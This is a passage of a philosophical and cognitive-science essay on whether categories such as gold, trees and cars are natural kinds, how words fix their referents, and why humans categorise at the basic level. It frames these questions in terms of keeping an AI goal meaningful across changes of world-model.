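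The sceptics answer that a system needs to know something about values even to recognise which cases are ambiguous. Moving a dog across a room and turning it into its mirror image are both simple geometric operations. People who had never heard of left-handed and right-handed molecules would not think to flag the mirror image as ambiguous, and when the mirrored dog died, they would find nothing wrong with its organs.

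The critics have a good case that a reporter can be useful without being able to answer everything. A predictor that models digestion well enough will predict that the mirror-image dog starves, and the reporter could tell that to people who care about the dog. The sceptics' reply is most convincing in cases like the carbon-14 crystal, where there is no similar fact left to report.

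## Natural kinds: which groupings are more than convention

The line between carbon and nitrogen does not seem to depend on what anyone values, even though a crystal of carbon-14 may be a borderline case of diamond. A carbon nucleus has six protons and a nitrogen nucleus has seven, with no possible number in between. Philosophers call carbon a *natural kind*, a grouping that reflects the structure of the world and not only the classifier's convenience. If trees and cars were natural kinds too, a goal about them would still refer to something, no matter what physicists discovered next.

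The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) contrasts the metal zinc with an arbitrary group of Trajan's Column, the number two and Julius Caesar. "Cars manufactured in Germany" lies between them, because it is not arbitrary but does reflect human interests. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* points out that man-made substances such as synthetic elements can be natural kinds, so being man-made does not by itself rule out cars.

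*Conventionalists* hold that no classification is closer to the structure of the world than any other, so a botanist's categories are no closer than a cook's. The philosopher Ian Hacking replied that people can invent a category without deciding whether anything fits it. Paediatricians in Denver introduced the category of child abuse in 1961, and investigators found real cases. In the 1990s, an inquiry into reports of "satanic ritual abuse" in Britain found no evidence for any of them.

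### Gold, trees and cars

Gold is the easy case because every gold atom has 79 protons. Gold also has only one stable isotope, so questions like the one about carbon-14 hardly arise.

"Tree" does not name a single branch of plant evolution. An apple tree is more closely related to a strawberry plant than to an oak, and a palm is more closely related to grass than to either tree. Trees have evolved separately in many plant lineages, including ferns and, on the Galápagos Islands, relatives of the daisy. One reason is that taller plants get more light than their neighbours.

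These plants hold themselves up in different ways. An oak adds a layer of wood every year. A palm stiffens its stem with fibres and has no annual layers, and a tree fern gets much of its support from a sheath of roots. But the same mechanics applies to all of them. If two trunks are made of the same material and one is twice as tall, it has to be about 2.8 times as thick to be equally safe from buckling under its own weight.

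People group cars by what they do, which is to carry a few passengers along a road under their own power. Cars don't share an ancestry or a composition. A petrol car and an electric car do the same job with very different machinery.

Some philosophers require natural kinds to form a hierarchy, so that if two kinds overlap, one contains the other. Trees don't meet this requirement. Apple trees are in the rose family, but oaks are not, and strawberry plants are in the rose family but are not trees. Another common requirement is that there be no smooth transition from one kind to the next. Gold meets it, but trees and cars don't, because trees shade into shrubs and cars into vans. This requirement may be too strict, because biological species often shade into one another too, and philosophers long treated species as the best examples of natural kinds.

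### Why induction needs some groupings and not others

Much of the case for privileged groupings rests on induction, the step from observed cases to unobserved ones. In 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman introduced the word *grue*. An object is grue if someone examines it before a certain date, say 1 January 2050, and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. The same observations seem to support both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", but the two claims imply different colours for any emerald first examined after the date.

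Whether the definition of "grue" mentions a date depends on which words we start with. Let *bleen* mean the reverse of grue: blue if examined before 2050, and otherwise green. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" could define "green" as "grue if examined before 2050, and otherwise bleen", so to them "green" would be the word with a date in its definition. The date is therefore not a good reason to reject "grue", and logic alone does not determine which word to use for predictions.

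In *Natural Kinds*, Quine (1969) connected this puzzle to one about ravens. A black raven seems to support the claim that all ravens are black. That claim is logically equivalent to "all non-black things are non-ravens", so a green leaf, which is neither black nor a raven, ought to support it too. Quine answered both puzzles by arguing that induction works for groupings whose members are similar in the right way. These include ravens and green things but exclude non-ravens and grue things.

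People have an inborn sense of similarity, and Quine thought natural selection explains why it is often reliable. Scientists correct it as they learn more. For example, things of the same colour seem alike but often have nothing deeper in common. Quine expected each mature science to replace the general idea of similarity with its own measure. A zoologist, for instance, can compare two animals by how recently they shared an ancestor.

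A botanist who applied that measure to plants would group the apple tree with the strawberry and stop using "tree" as a category. An ecologist studying how forests shade the ground would have no reason to give it up. Whether "tree" is a good category for induction therefore depends partly on what someone wants to predict.

### Names for a hidden structure

Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued in the 1970s that people can refer to a natural kind without knowing what it is. In effect, speakers point to samples and mean whatever is of the same kind. Gold is the element with 79 protons, so a metal that looked like gold but had a different number of protons would not be gold. Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where the rivers contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical structure. In his view, the English word "water" does not refer to that liquid, and did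 not refer to it even before anyone knew chemistry.

This is what a goal involving gold needs. A medieval king who wanted gold wanted the element with 79 protons, though he had never heard of protons, and the discovery of the atomic nucleus did not change what he had wanted. The samples and the world together determined the function from physical states to "gold", and nobody needed to be able to write it down.

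The philosopher Nathan Salmon showed that this argument needs a premise that does not follow from a theory of how names work. Suppose that water is whatever is the same substance as a given sample, and that the sample is H₂O. To conclude that all water must be H₂O, we also need the premise that being the same substance *means* having the same chemical structure. This premise matters for the carbon-14 crystal, which shares some but not all of ordinary diamond's structure.

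Trees have no hidden structure that sets them apart from other plants. If "tree" meant whatever shares a hidden structure with this oak, it would cover either only oaks or all plants, depending on the structure chosen. Putnam thought that even words for artefacts work partly like "gold". He argued that if pencils turned out to be living organisms, people would not conclude that pencils had never existed. This shows that "artefact" is not part of the meaning of "pencil", but it leaves open what pencils have in common, and the same question arises for cars.

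### Clusters held together by a mechanism

In *Realism, Anti-Foundationalism and the Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds*, Boyd (1991) argues that many kinds are *homeostatic property clusters*, sets of properties that often occur together because some mechanism keeps them together. A member can lack some of these properties, and the members of a kind need not all share a defining property.

Boyd's main example is biological species. Members of a species tend to resemble one another because they interbreed and often face the same environment. Some borderline cases are unavoidable, since a new species forms through populations that are intermediate between it and the old one. Boyd argues that a definition with sharp borders would hide this fact and so would be worse science.

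Trees fit this account well. Height, a thick self-supporting stem, a long life and a raised crown tend to go together. Competition for light favours height, and a plant that grew tall without thickening its stem would fall over. A banana plant is a borderline case because it is tall and gives shade, but its "trunk" consists of tightly wrapped leaf bases and dies after fruiting. On Boyd's account, there need not be any further fact about whether it is really a tree.

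Cars are less clearly a natural kind. Boyd distinguishes kinds that people use for prediction and explanation, such as "gene", from kinds that mostly serve a convention, such as "fish fork". Some kinds are a mixture. Legal marriage in New York State, for example, involves consent, which psychologists can study, but also somewhat arbitrary rules about who may perform the ceremony. "Car" seems to be a mixture too. Many features of cars occur together because of the size of human bodies and the mechanics of wheels on roads, but legislators decide which vehicles count as cars and which as trucks.

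Hacking objected that social categories do not mark divisions in nature, because the things classified change in response to the classification. For instance, if fuel-economy rules are looser for trucks than for cars, manufacturers have a reason to build cars that legally count as trucks. Boyd replied that classification has this effect through ordinary causes. The rule changes which vehicles exist by changing what factories build, and anyone can study the result like any other fact.

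Carl Craver raised a different difficulty: the boundaries between mechanisms may depend partly on convention. Competition for light in a rainforest and in a pine plantation could count as one mechanism or two. Matthew Slater therefore proposed requiring only that a cluster be stable enough to support predictions, whatever keeps it stable. This avoids Craver's problem, but without a mechanism it is harder to tell whether the cluster would hold together in conditions nobody has observed.

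### One kind in many materials

Oaks, palms and tree ferns illustrate *multiple realisability*, which means that things with very different physical make-ups can belong to the same kind. In *Special Sciences* (1974), Jerry Fodor used the example of an economic law about monetary exchange, which covers payments by banknote, cheque and shell beads. Every payment is a physical event, but a physical description of all possible payments would be an enormous list of alternatives, and physicists have no law that covers everything on it. Fodor concluded that economics has kinds of its own, although everything it studies is physical.

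Jaegwon Kim, in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction* (1992), used the example of jade, a word that covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. If a geologist tested 1,000 pieces of jade and all happened to be jadeite, the results would give no good reason to expect the same of nephrite. Jade is therefore a category that does not support induction. Kim argued that the same holds for any kind whose members differ enough physically, because each member gets its causal powers from its material. If the materials have different powers, a discovery about some members need not hold for the rest.

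Trees provide evidence for both sides. The rings in a trunk reveal the age of an oak or a pine but not of a palm, as Kim would predict. Yet the rules for how thick a tall trunk has to be also apply to palms, after allowing for the material. Similarly, electric cars need no engine oil, but doubling a car's speed roughly quadruples its braking distance whatever powers it.

Kim's argument therefore seems hasty, because different materials can behave alike when a constraint outside them, such as gravity, rules out the alternatives. Fodor replied to Kim in 1997 that stable large-scale regularities plainly arise from very varied small-scale events, even if nobody can say why. Engineers can explain why this happens for trunks and brakes. So a category can be natural for some predictions and not for others.

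### Equally real groupings, or more and less natural ones

John Dupré's *promiscuous realism* holds that there are countless ways of sorting things into kinds, that they cut across one another, and that many are equally real. Calla lilies and canna lilies are lilies to a florist but not to a botanist, and Dupré regards both classifications as legitimate. His view differs from conventionalism because the florist and the botanist are both responding to real similarities, and their interests only determine which similarities matter to them. So grouping plants by descent and grouping them by growth form can both be correct, even if neither grouping fits inside the other.

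David Lewis thought that some groupings are more natural than others, regardless of anyone's interests. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), he counts any class of things, however arbitrary, as a property. Any two objects then share infinitely many properties, so sharing a property does not make them similar. Only a small minority of properties, the *natural* ones, account for similarity and for what things can cause. For example, Dorr and Hawthorne write in *Naturalness* that Lewis would call being negatively charged much more natural than being either negatively charged or part of a spoon.

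In *Putnam's Paradox* (Lewis, 1984), the most natural properties are those of fundamental physics, such as mass and charge. Other properties are less natural the longer their definitions in those terms. Cats, pencils and puddles need long definitions, but arbitrary classes need far longer ones. This is a reason to prefer "tree" to an absurd category such as "is a tree or weighs an even number of grams", because defining the latter requires defining "tree" and then adding another clause.

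The measure gives stranger results when neither category contains the other. "Contains carbon and weighs more than a kilogram" is much easier to define in physical terms than "tree", so by this measure it is more natural, though hardly anyone has a use for it. If physicists replaced mass and charge with something more fundamental, the lengths of all these definitions could change. Dorr and Hawthorne report that some philosophers have taken up the notion of naturalness enthusiastically, while others regard it as a serious mistake.

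### How a word gets its referent

Even if the world contains natural groupings, something has to connect a particular word to a particular grouping. Putnam argued that the truth of a theory isn't enough to make this connection, because almost any consistent theory can be made true of almost any world.

Suppose a garden contains only a bench, a pond and a stone, and someone's theory of it is "There is exactly one tree, it is alive, and it is not a bench." The theory seems false, but every part of it is true if "tree" and "alive" apply to the pond and "bench" applies to the bench.

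The general argument works in the same way. If a theory is consistent, some possible arrangement of objects would make it true. As long as the world contains enough objects, we can pair them with the objects in that arrangement and let each word apply to the counterparts of whatever it applied to there. The argument depends only on how many things the world contains. If any interpretation that makes our best theory true counts as the right one, our best theory can hardly be false.

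A natural reply is that "tree" refers to trees because trees cause people to use the word. Putnam called this "just more theory", because the words "refer" and "causes" in the sentence "words refer to what causes their use" also need an interpretation, and they too can be matched with something that makes the sentence true. Lewis answers that this misunderstands the proposal, which requires an interpretation to *respect* the causal links, not just to make a sentence about them true. Lewis admits that a sceptic can always ask what the words in this answer refer to, but that does not make the sceptic right.

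Lewis's own constraint concerns the referents rather than their causes. Natural properties are more eligible to be referred to than unnatural ones, so the correct interpretation is the one that best balances making people's beliefs true against assigning natural referents to their words. Philosophers call this *reference magnetism*. Objects also vary in eligibility. Lewis compares a cat named Bruce with a cat-shaped region of whatever matter is a few steps behind him. Bruce is a much more eligible referent because the density and chemical composition of matter change abruptly at his boundary, as they do at the boundaries of most trees and cars.

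Lewis applies the same constraint to beliefs and desires, which matters more for a theory of values. Suppose a gardener can't tell whether a distant stranger is happy or miserable, and will behave the same way in either case. On a sensible interpretation, the gardener thinks there is a 90% chance that the stranger is happy, and values the stranger's happiness at 10 and misery at 0. A perverse interpretation swaps happiness and misery in both the probabilities and the values. The expected value is 9 either way, so both interpretations fit everything the gardener does. Lewis rules out perverse interpretations by presuming that people have reasonable beliefs and desires, and that these concern fairly natural properties. For example, people want a long life, rather than a long life unless they were born on a Monday.

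Some odd interpretations are harmless to a goal. Suppose each object has exactly one shadow, and let "the oak" refer to the oak's shadow and "alive" apply to the shadows of living things. "The oak is alive" is still true exactly when the oak is alive, so a goal to make that sentence true is unaffected. The interpretation of the garden is dangerous because it makes "there is a tree" true where there are no trees. *Lewis on magnetism*, a reply to two other commentators on Lewis, stresses that the constraint is meant to deal with this second kind of case, by making false some sentences that would otherwise be true.

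Whether the constraint picks out the right everyday objects is less clear, because trees are so far from fundamental physics. *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility* (Williams 2011) considers several repairs. One treats some large-scale properties as natural in their own right, and another makes eligibility "parochial", or dependent on a more local standard. A local standard would make "tree" more eligible than "contains carbon and weighs more than a kilogram". But the more closely the standard follows human concerns, the less it can explain how the world itself singles out trees.

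### Pointing at a tree

Suppose someone points at an oak and says "tree". The object they are pointing at is a particular individual, but it is also an oak, a plant, a living thing, a piece of wood and a source of shade. Causal contact with it does not determine which of these the word refers to, because all of them are present whenever the oak is. Michael Devitt and Kim Sterelny called this the *qua problem*, from the Latin word for "as", because the question is whether the speaker is pointing at the oak as a plant, as a source of shade or as something else.

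More samples help narrow down what "tree" means. Pointing at a pine and a palm as well as an oak rules out "oak", and saying "not a tree" of a strawberry plant and a log rules out "plant" and "wood". But any finite list leaves some possibilities open. For example, if nobody points at a banana plant, the list may fit both "tall plant with a trunk" and "tall plant that gives shade".

Reference magnetism could even make matters worse. If all the samples used to fix the meaning of "tree" happen to be oaks, and "oak" is more natural than "tree", then reference magnetism favors oaks as the referent. Devitt and Sterelny respond that the speaker must also have some description in mind, such as "plant of this general shape". That seems right for trees, but the words in the description need referents too, so the theory of reference is still incomplete.

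### Which accounts give a goal a definite object

These accounts have very different consequences for a goal that has to survive an ontology shift, the replacement of one world-model by another. If conventionalism is true, what the goal refers to depends on how people talk. Someone could then satisfy a goal to plant more trees by persuading people to call plastic pillars "trees". A goal can avoid this by referring to the convention of a particular time, but people at that time may never have settled the difficult cases.

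Kripke and Putnam's account works very well for gold and poorly for trees and cars. Even for gold, someone has to decide which underlying property matters. Physicists could discover that protons are made of something unexpected without affecting the king's goal, but if they discovered that gold consists of two substances, as jade does, someone would have to choose what counts as gold.

Boyd's clusters are the better candidate for trees. A new theory of quarks would not change how much light reaches a forest floor or how thick a trunk has to be, so the cluster would remain and a goal could still refer to it. The goal would have a clear core and vague borders, which is appropriate if the borderline cases depend on values. The account is less helpful when people value something for reasons that have little to do with prediction. Someone who loves trees for their shade may also care about the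 banana plant, and a better theory of plant growth cannot show that they shouldn't. With cars, the cluster itself also changes over time, so a goal written today may fit the vehicles of 2060 badly.

Dupré's account gives a goal real objects to refer to but no way to choose among them. "Protect the lilies" has a definite meaning only once someone specifies whether a florist or a botanist is speaking. Lewis offers a way to choose, which also helps with goals that refer to nothing. If any interpretation that made a theory true were acceptable, a theory about ghosts would always be about something. If referents must also be reasonably natural, there may be no acceptable interpretation that makes the theory true, in which case the believer is wrong. But Lewis gives no procedure for measuring naturalness or for weighing it against people's beliefs, so his account defines a correct translation without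 providing a way to find one.

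## Why human minds sort the world at the scale of trees and cars

Psychologists can measure how readily people use a category, whether or not it is natural in Lewis's sense. An object in a car park may be a vehicle, a car and a sports car, but nearly everyone will call it a car. Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976), in *Basic Objects in Natural Categories*, call this middle level the *basic level*. They ran twelve experiments to find out what distinguishes it.

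### "Car", "vehicle" and "sports car"

Rosch and colleagues start from the fact that certain attributes tend to occur together. For example, an animal with feathers is more likely to have wings than an animal with fur. Narrow categories let people predict more about each object, while broad ones give them fewer distinctions to remember. They propose that the basic level is the broadest level at which the members of a category still share many attributes.

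In the first experiment, 200 students listed the attributes of familiar things, with 20 students for each word. The researchers counted an attribute if at least six students listed it. "Vehicle" had 4 attributes. Cars, buses and trucks had 8.7 on average, and narrower categories such as sports cars had 11.2. For furniture, the count rose from 3 to 9.0 for chairs, tables and lamps, but only to 10.3 for narrower categories such as kitchen chairs.

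Bodily movements showed a sharper break. Students who described how they move when they use a vehicle agreed on 1 movement for vehicles in general, 18.0 for the basic categories and 18.2 for the narrower ones. The researchers also averaged pairs of outlines. When both outlines came from the same basic category, such as two cars, students named the object correctly 78% of the time. When one was a car and the other a motorcycle, students identified the result as a vehicle no better than chance, unless they could still recognise one of the originals.

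People also recognise objects fastest at this level. Students who heard a name and then saw a picture took 535 milliseconds to confirm that the two matched when the name was basic, 591 when it was broader and 659 when it was narrower. When other students named pictures freely, about 98% of their answers were basic names, even when a set contained two pictures that only a narrower name could distinguish. Three-year-olds who had to pick the two matching pictures out of three were right 99% of the time if the match was two cars, but 55% of the time if it was a car and a train.

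The researchers had expected "oak" and "maple" to be basic and "tree" to be a broader category like "vehicle". But students listed 9 attributes for trees and only 10.3 for oaks, maples and birches, so for these students "tree" was on the same level as "car".

The level also depends on what a person knows. One participant, a former aircraft mechanic, listed many attributes of particular kinds of aeroplane that the other students did not know. Tanaka and Taylor (1991) tested this and found that experts sort things into narrow categories as quickly as into basic ones, and use the narrow names just as often, but only within their own field. Unusual members of a category are also an exception. People tend to call a penguin a penguin rather than a bird, and Rosch and colleagues expected palm trees to stand apart from other trees in the same way.

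### Measuring the basic level

Rosch and colleagues tried to define the basic level as the one where categories have the highest total *cue validity*. An attribute's cue validity for a category is the probability that something with that attribute belongs to the category, and the total is the sum over the category's attributes. The psychologist Gregory Murphy objected in 1982 that this definition cannot work because it always favors the broadest category. Every car is a vehicle, so any attribute makes "vehicle" at least as probable as "car".

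James Corter and Mark Gluck later proposed a measure that avoids the problem, *category utility*:

P(c) · Σ [P(f | c)² − P(f)²],

where *c* is a category and *f* runs over all attributes. The sum measures how much better someone can guess an object's attributes after learning its category. The factor P(c) gives more weight to categories that apply often.

Suppose the world contains eight equally common things: two cars, two trucks, two chairs and two tables, each of a different type. All vehicles share one attribute and all furniture shares another. Cars, trucks, chairs and tables each have five attributes of their own, and each of the eight things has one unique attribute. "Vehicle" then scores 0.94, "car" 1.16 and "sports car" 0.64. We learn slightly more from knowing that something is a sports car than from knowing it is a car, but only half as many things are sports cars.

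Later experiments have also found the basic-level advantage, but researchers still dispute its explanation. *The effects of sensorimotor and linguistic information on the basic-level advantage* (van Hoef, Connell and Lynott, 2023) reports a preregistered experiment in which 30 people took 37 milliseconds longer to confirm a narrow name such as "Labrador" than a basic name such as "dog", and 84 milliseconds longer for a broad name such as "animal". The researchers also measured the distance between concepts, based on how strongly people say they experience each one through six senses and five parts of the body. This distance predicted response times somewhat better than the three levels did, but the levels predicted errors far better.

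If the sensory account is right, people may not need separate levels in memory. But the calculation for this experiment assumed that people silently name every picture of a dog "dog", and that assumption already includes much of the preference that needs explaining.

The advantage also depends on the task. Marc Macé and colleagues reported in 2009 that people who glimpse a photograph can tell it shows an animal sooner than they can tell it shows a bird.

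### What infants expect of an object

Children divide what they see into separate things long before they can name cars. Philip Kellman and Elizabeth Spelke showed this in 1983 with four-month-olds, relying on infants' tendency to look longer at new things than at familiar ones. The infants watched a rod move back and forth behind a block that hid its middle. The researchers then removed the block and showed either a complete rod or two short pieces with a gap between them. The infants looked longer at the two pieces, which suggests that they had taken the rod to be a single thing.

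When the rod stayed still behind the block, the infants showed no such preference, even though its visible ends were aligned and had the same colour. They seem to have relied on the ends moving together. Spelke later argued that infants expect objects to be *cohesive*, meaning that their parts stay connected as they move, and *bounded*, meaning that they remain distinct from whatever is next to them.

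It is unclear how much of this is inborn. Alan Slater and colleagues found in 1990 that newborns looked longer at the complete rod, as if they had seen only two separate ends. Two-month-olds did better when the block was narrower. Newborns may have to learn to see the rod as whole, or their eyesight may not yet be good enough.

Expecting objects to be cohesive also falls far short of having a concept of cars. Fei Xu and Susan Carey (1996) showed infants a toy duck that came out from one side of a screen and went back, then a ball that did the same from the other side. When the screen dropped to reveal only one object, twelve-month-olds looked longer than usual, but ten-month-olds did not. The younger infants did expect two objects if they had seen both at once. Other researchers have found that infants succeed earlier with simpler displays, so the exact age is disputed. Jean Mandler and Laraine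 McDonough found that infants distinguished toy animals from toy vehicles before they distinguished dogs from fish, which suggests that basic categories such as "dog" may not be the first ones children form.

Spelke's principles fit dogs and cars better than trees. A dog crosses a room as a unit, but a tree stays attached to the ground, and its branches move separately in the wind. So infant perception helps explain why people think in terms of objects, but people need some other reason to treat a tree as an object.

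### Plants and animals in different cultures

The anthropologist Brent Berlin argued that people everywhere divide up living things in mostly similar ways, which would suggest that basic categories are not just a habit of American students. In his view, people notice groups at about the level of the biological genus, such as oaks and maples, and languages name these plant groups first. Berlin, Dennis Breedlove and Peter Raven studied the Tzeltal Maya of southern Mexico and recorded 471 plant names at this level. About three in five matched a single botanical species, and most of the others covered several.

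This seems to conflict with the finding that "tree" is basic. Rosch and colleagues considered whether Berlin was wrong, since oaks and maples worldwide overlap in the shape of their leaves, seeds and crowns. Berlin replied that people who name plants live in one place and meet only a few species of each genus, so their local oaks and maples look quite distinct. Rosch and colleagues concluded that plants probably have two possible basic levels, and that their city-dwelling students did not know enough about trees to use the lower one.

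An experiment by John Coley, Douglas Medin and Scott Atran (1997) complicates this explanation, because it suggests that people may name things at one level and make predictions at another. They asked American students and Itza' Maya villagers in Guatemala whether a property of one group of living things, such as susceptibility to a disease, would extend to a broader group. Both the students and the villagers were willing to extend it to all members of a genus-like category such as "oak", but much less willing to extend it to all trees. The students expected oaks to share hidden properties even though they could say little about what these were.

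Cultures disagree more about broader groups. The anthropologist Ralph Bulmer reported in 1967 that the Kalam of New Guinea class bats with birds but put the cassowary, a large flightless bird, in a category of its own. He linked the cassowary's separate category partly to its place in Kalam ritual and ideas about kinship. American students and the Itza' sorted their local mammals in broadly similar ways, but the Itza' relied more on ecology when judging how widely a disease would spread.

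"Tree" is one of the more common broad categories across languages. Cecil Brown's surveys of plant names suggest that it is usually the first broad plant term to appear in a language, and many languages have a word for "tree" but none for "plant".

### Compression and the naming of colours

A one-tonne tree contains about 10²⁹ atoms, while a human brain has only about 10¹⁴ connections between nerve cells, so people have to describe the tree more coarsely than atom by atom. It is harder to decide which coarse description is best. In 1999, Naftali Tishby and colleagues introduced the *information bottleneck*, a way to state that problem precisely.

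Suppose a speaker has a meaning M in mind and chooses a word W, from which a listener tries to work out something about the world, Y. The best system of words is the one that minimises

I(M; W) − β · I(W; Y).

The first term is the system's complexity, or how much information the words carry about the speaker's meaning. The second contains its accuracy, or how much information about the world reaches the listener. The number β sets how much complexity a bit of accuracy is worth.

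For example, a speaker might need to name four equally common shades: light red, dark red, light blue and dark blue. The speaker never confuses red with blue, but judges lightness correctly only 80% of the time. A single word for all four shades has zero complexity and zero accuracy. The two words "red" and "blue" have a complexity of 1 bit and an accuracy of 1 bit. Four words have a complexity of 2 bits but an accuracy of only 1.28 bits, because the speaker's judgments of lightness are unreliable. Of these three systems, the single word is best if β is below 1, two words are best between 1 and about 3.6, and four words are best above that.

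Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018) tested this account on real languages in *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle*. Their main data came from the World Color Survey, in which speakers of 110 languages from non-industrial societies named 330 coloured chips. The survey averaged 24 speakers per language, according to *Methodology for using a Bayesian nonparametric model to uncover universal patterns*. Zaslavsky and colleagues added American English.

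They placed the chips in a standard model of human colour vision and represented each meaning as a bell-shaped distribution around one chip, since people cannot tell very similar colours apart. They also estimated how often speakers need to talk about each colour, and used the same estimate for every language. Only β varied between languages.

Every language came close to the theoretical limit. For languages the researchers left out when making their estimates, the average departure from the optimum was 0.18, compared with 0.70 under an older model that measured complexity by counting colour words. The artificial systems also resembled the real ones. On a scale where 0 means identical, the average difference was 0.18, compared with 0.47 for the older model. To check whether choosing a separate β for each language had made the fit too easy, the researchers instead required each artificial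 system to be exactly as complex as the real one. The results were nearly the same.

*Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding* (2019) extends the method to objects. For animals, the optimal systems reproduce parts of the order in which Brown says languages add broad animal terms. This brings the theory closer to trees and cars, though it has been tested most thoroughly on colours.

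Later work has mostly concerned how languages become efficient. In *Communicative Efficiency or Iconic Learning*, Gyevnar, Dagan and colleagues (2022) replicated a bottleneck model of colour naming and asked whether the pressure towards efficiency comes from people learning a language or using it. *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems* (2023) argues for a combination of the two.

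People can draw similar boundaries between colours without sharing a vocabulary. *Hadza Color Terms Are Sparse, Diverse, and Distributed* reports that among the Hadza, a people of northern Tanzania, the typical speaker named only about half of 23 coloured tiles, and the most common answer was "don't know". Different speakers often used different words for the same tile. Even so, 74% of the groups of tiles that individual speakers formed fell entirely within a single colour category found across the world's languages.

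### What people keep in mind when they plan

Limited resources also affect how people think about a particular task. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, asked people to move a dot through mazes on a screen. Each maze had a fixed central cross of walls and seven other obstacles whose positions changed every time. People could see the whole maze, so they had ignored anything missing from their mental picture of it.

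In the model that Ho and colleagues tested, a person selects a set of obstacles *c*, makes the best plan for a maze containing only those obstacles, and then carries out that plan in the real maze. The value of the simplified picture is

VOR(c) = U(π_c) − |c|,

where U(π_c) is how well the plan works in reality and |c| is the number of obstacles in the picture. Suppose each step costs one point. If ignoring a wall would lead to six extra steps, it is worth one point to keep the wall in mind. Ignoring an obstacle in an unused corner costs nothing, so the best picture leaves it out.

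In the first experiment, 161 people completed twelve mazes and then rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. They reported more awareness of the obstacles that the model predicted they would represent. This might have happened because those obstacles were near the route, so Ho and colleagues designed mazes in which some obstacles were far from the best route but still mattered for choosing it. To test memory, they showed 78 people two possible positions and asked which one had contained an obstacle. The model predicted accuracy and confidence, and it contributed more to the overall fit than any of ten alternatives, which included other theories of planning and simple visual cues.

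Jason da Silva Castanheira, Nicholas Shea and Stephen Fleming reported in 2025 that people find it easier to form a useful simplified picture of a maze when the relevant obstacles are close together or on the same side. So people seem to balance usefulness against simplicity within the limits of visual attention. Ho and colleagues leave open how people find a good simplification without first considering everything they will ignore.

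The maze experiments show how people select from a given set of objects. They cannot explain why people see a wall as a unit, because the researchers decided what counted as one obstacle. People can also value something they ignore while planning, as Wentworth's example of a utility function with a term for each person showed.

### Whether another mind would choose the same categories

These findings explain much of why human categories are macroscopic. The naked eye cannot make out anything much smaller than a tenth of a millimetre, and hands cannot move a chosen atom. People can plant a tree, climb it or cut it down, and these actions affect all its atoms together. Memory is too small to hold a finer description, which would rarely change what anyone does anyway.

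But each of these reasons involves something about humans. Sam and Jan, who study how brains might form shared concepts, ask whether aliens would understand trees as we do, since their computational limits might be completely different. The information bottleneck cannot answer this alone, because its results depend on what the speaker can perceive, what the speaker needs to communicate, and the value of β. For a second speaker, who always judges lightness correctly but mistakes red for blue 20% of the time, the best two words are "light" and "dark". Both speakers' systems have a complexity of 1 bit and an accuracy of 1 bit, but they divide the same four shades differently.

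In *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems* (2021), Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues report that artificial networks playing a colour-discrimination game developed names that balance complexity and accuracy much as human languages do. They conclude that efficient colour naming does not depend on human biology. That may be true of the efficiency, but two equally efficient systems can still have different boundaries between colours.

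Rosch and colleagues similarly argue that a dog must categorize objects differently from people, because it can smell differences that people cannot and its body moves differently. Part of what unites cars is the way people sit in them and steer them, which means nothing to a dog. Rosch and colleagues also hold that people can ignore or exaggerate the correlations among attributes but cannot create them. Any creature able to detect both feathers and wings could discover that they go together, whatever its size or shape.

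That gives some reason to expect different minds to share categories, especially those like birds, whose features tightly cluster together. It gives less reason to expect them to agree on the level of description. A mind with far more memory might treat every oak as a separate category, and a mind the size of an ant might divide the same oak into bark, leaves and acorns without ever needing a concept of the whole tree.

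## When a coarse description predicts its own future

An ant-sized mind and a human mind could both describe the same oak correctly, at different levels. One way to tell a good description from an arbitrary one is to check whether the properties it includes can be used to predict their own future values. Suppose someone knows a tree's position, height and health this year. If they can predict the same things for next year about as well as someone who also knows where every atom is, they can ignore the atoms for that purpose. The tree is then at least a useful object for making predictions, and some philosophers think this usefulness is what makes it real.

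### Gliders in the Game of Life

*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) begins with a picture made of ten rows of ninety dots, which form black and white bars apart from a few strays. Listing every dot takes 900 bits, but describing the bars and listing the exceptions takes far fewer. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has found that description. With enough stray dots, the list of exceptions grows so long that describing the bars saves nothing.

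Dennett's next example is the Game of Life, the simulated grid in which Wentworth and Lorell's imaginary agent wanted gliders. If exactly three of a cell's eight neighbours are on, the cell will be on at the next step. If exactly two are on, it stays as it is. Otherwise, it will be off. A glider is a pattern of five cells that are on, and it reappears every four steps one cell further along a diagonal, even though no cell moves and the rule includes nothing about movement.

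On a grid of 100 by 100 cells whose opposite edges join up, a full description takes 10,000 bits. If the grid contains one glider and nothing else, four numbers totaling about 17 bits are enough: its row, its column, which of four directions it is heading, and which of four phases it is in. Someone who gets the glider's position after 40 steps by applying the rule has to update 10,000 cells 40 times. Someone who knows it is a glider heading down and to the right can add 10 to its row and 10 to its column.

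The short description loses nothing in this case, because the four numbers determine the state of every cell. If the grid contains anything else, the description omits it, even a block of four cells in the glider's path that may destroy the glider. *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life* divides the possible disturbances to a glider into those that destroy it and those that do not. Predictions about gliders are therefore reliable only if nothing destructive gets in the way. Likewise, a forester who expects an oak to be taller next year assumes that nobody will fell it.

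Runestone Academy's textbook chapter *Realism* argues that a glider can be real even though it does not consist of the same cells from one moment to the next. It points out that hurricanes are also just patterns of air flow, and that people do not keep the same cells either.

A coarse description can save much more calculation than it does for one glider. Dennett imagines a configuration of trillions of cells that works as a chess-playing computer. Someone who recognises this can predict what it will do by looking for a good chess move, without calculating any cells. They will sometimes be wrong, because the program may play badly or stray cells may break the machine.

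Dennett accepts that the same data can contain rival patterns. One person might bet on a simple pattern and tolerate many errors, while another bets on a complicated pattern and makes fewer. Both can get rich from their bets, even if they disagree about which parts of the data are noise. Dennett thinks there may be no deeper fact that makes one of them right, and he declines to say whether this view is a form of realism.

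Millhouse (2021) finds it unclear how realist the account is and proposes a stricter criterion, under which a pattern is really there only if a short program can interpret the physical system as containing it. For example, a program that finds gliders only has to search the grid for 16 small arrangements of cells.
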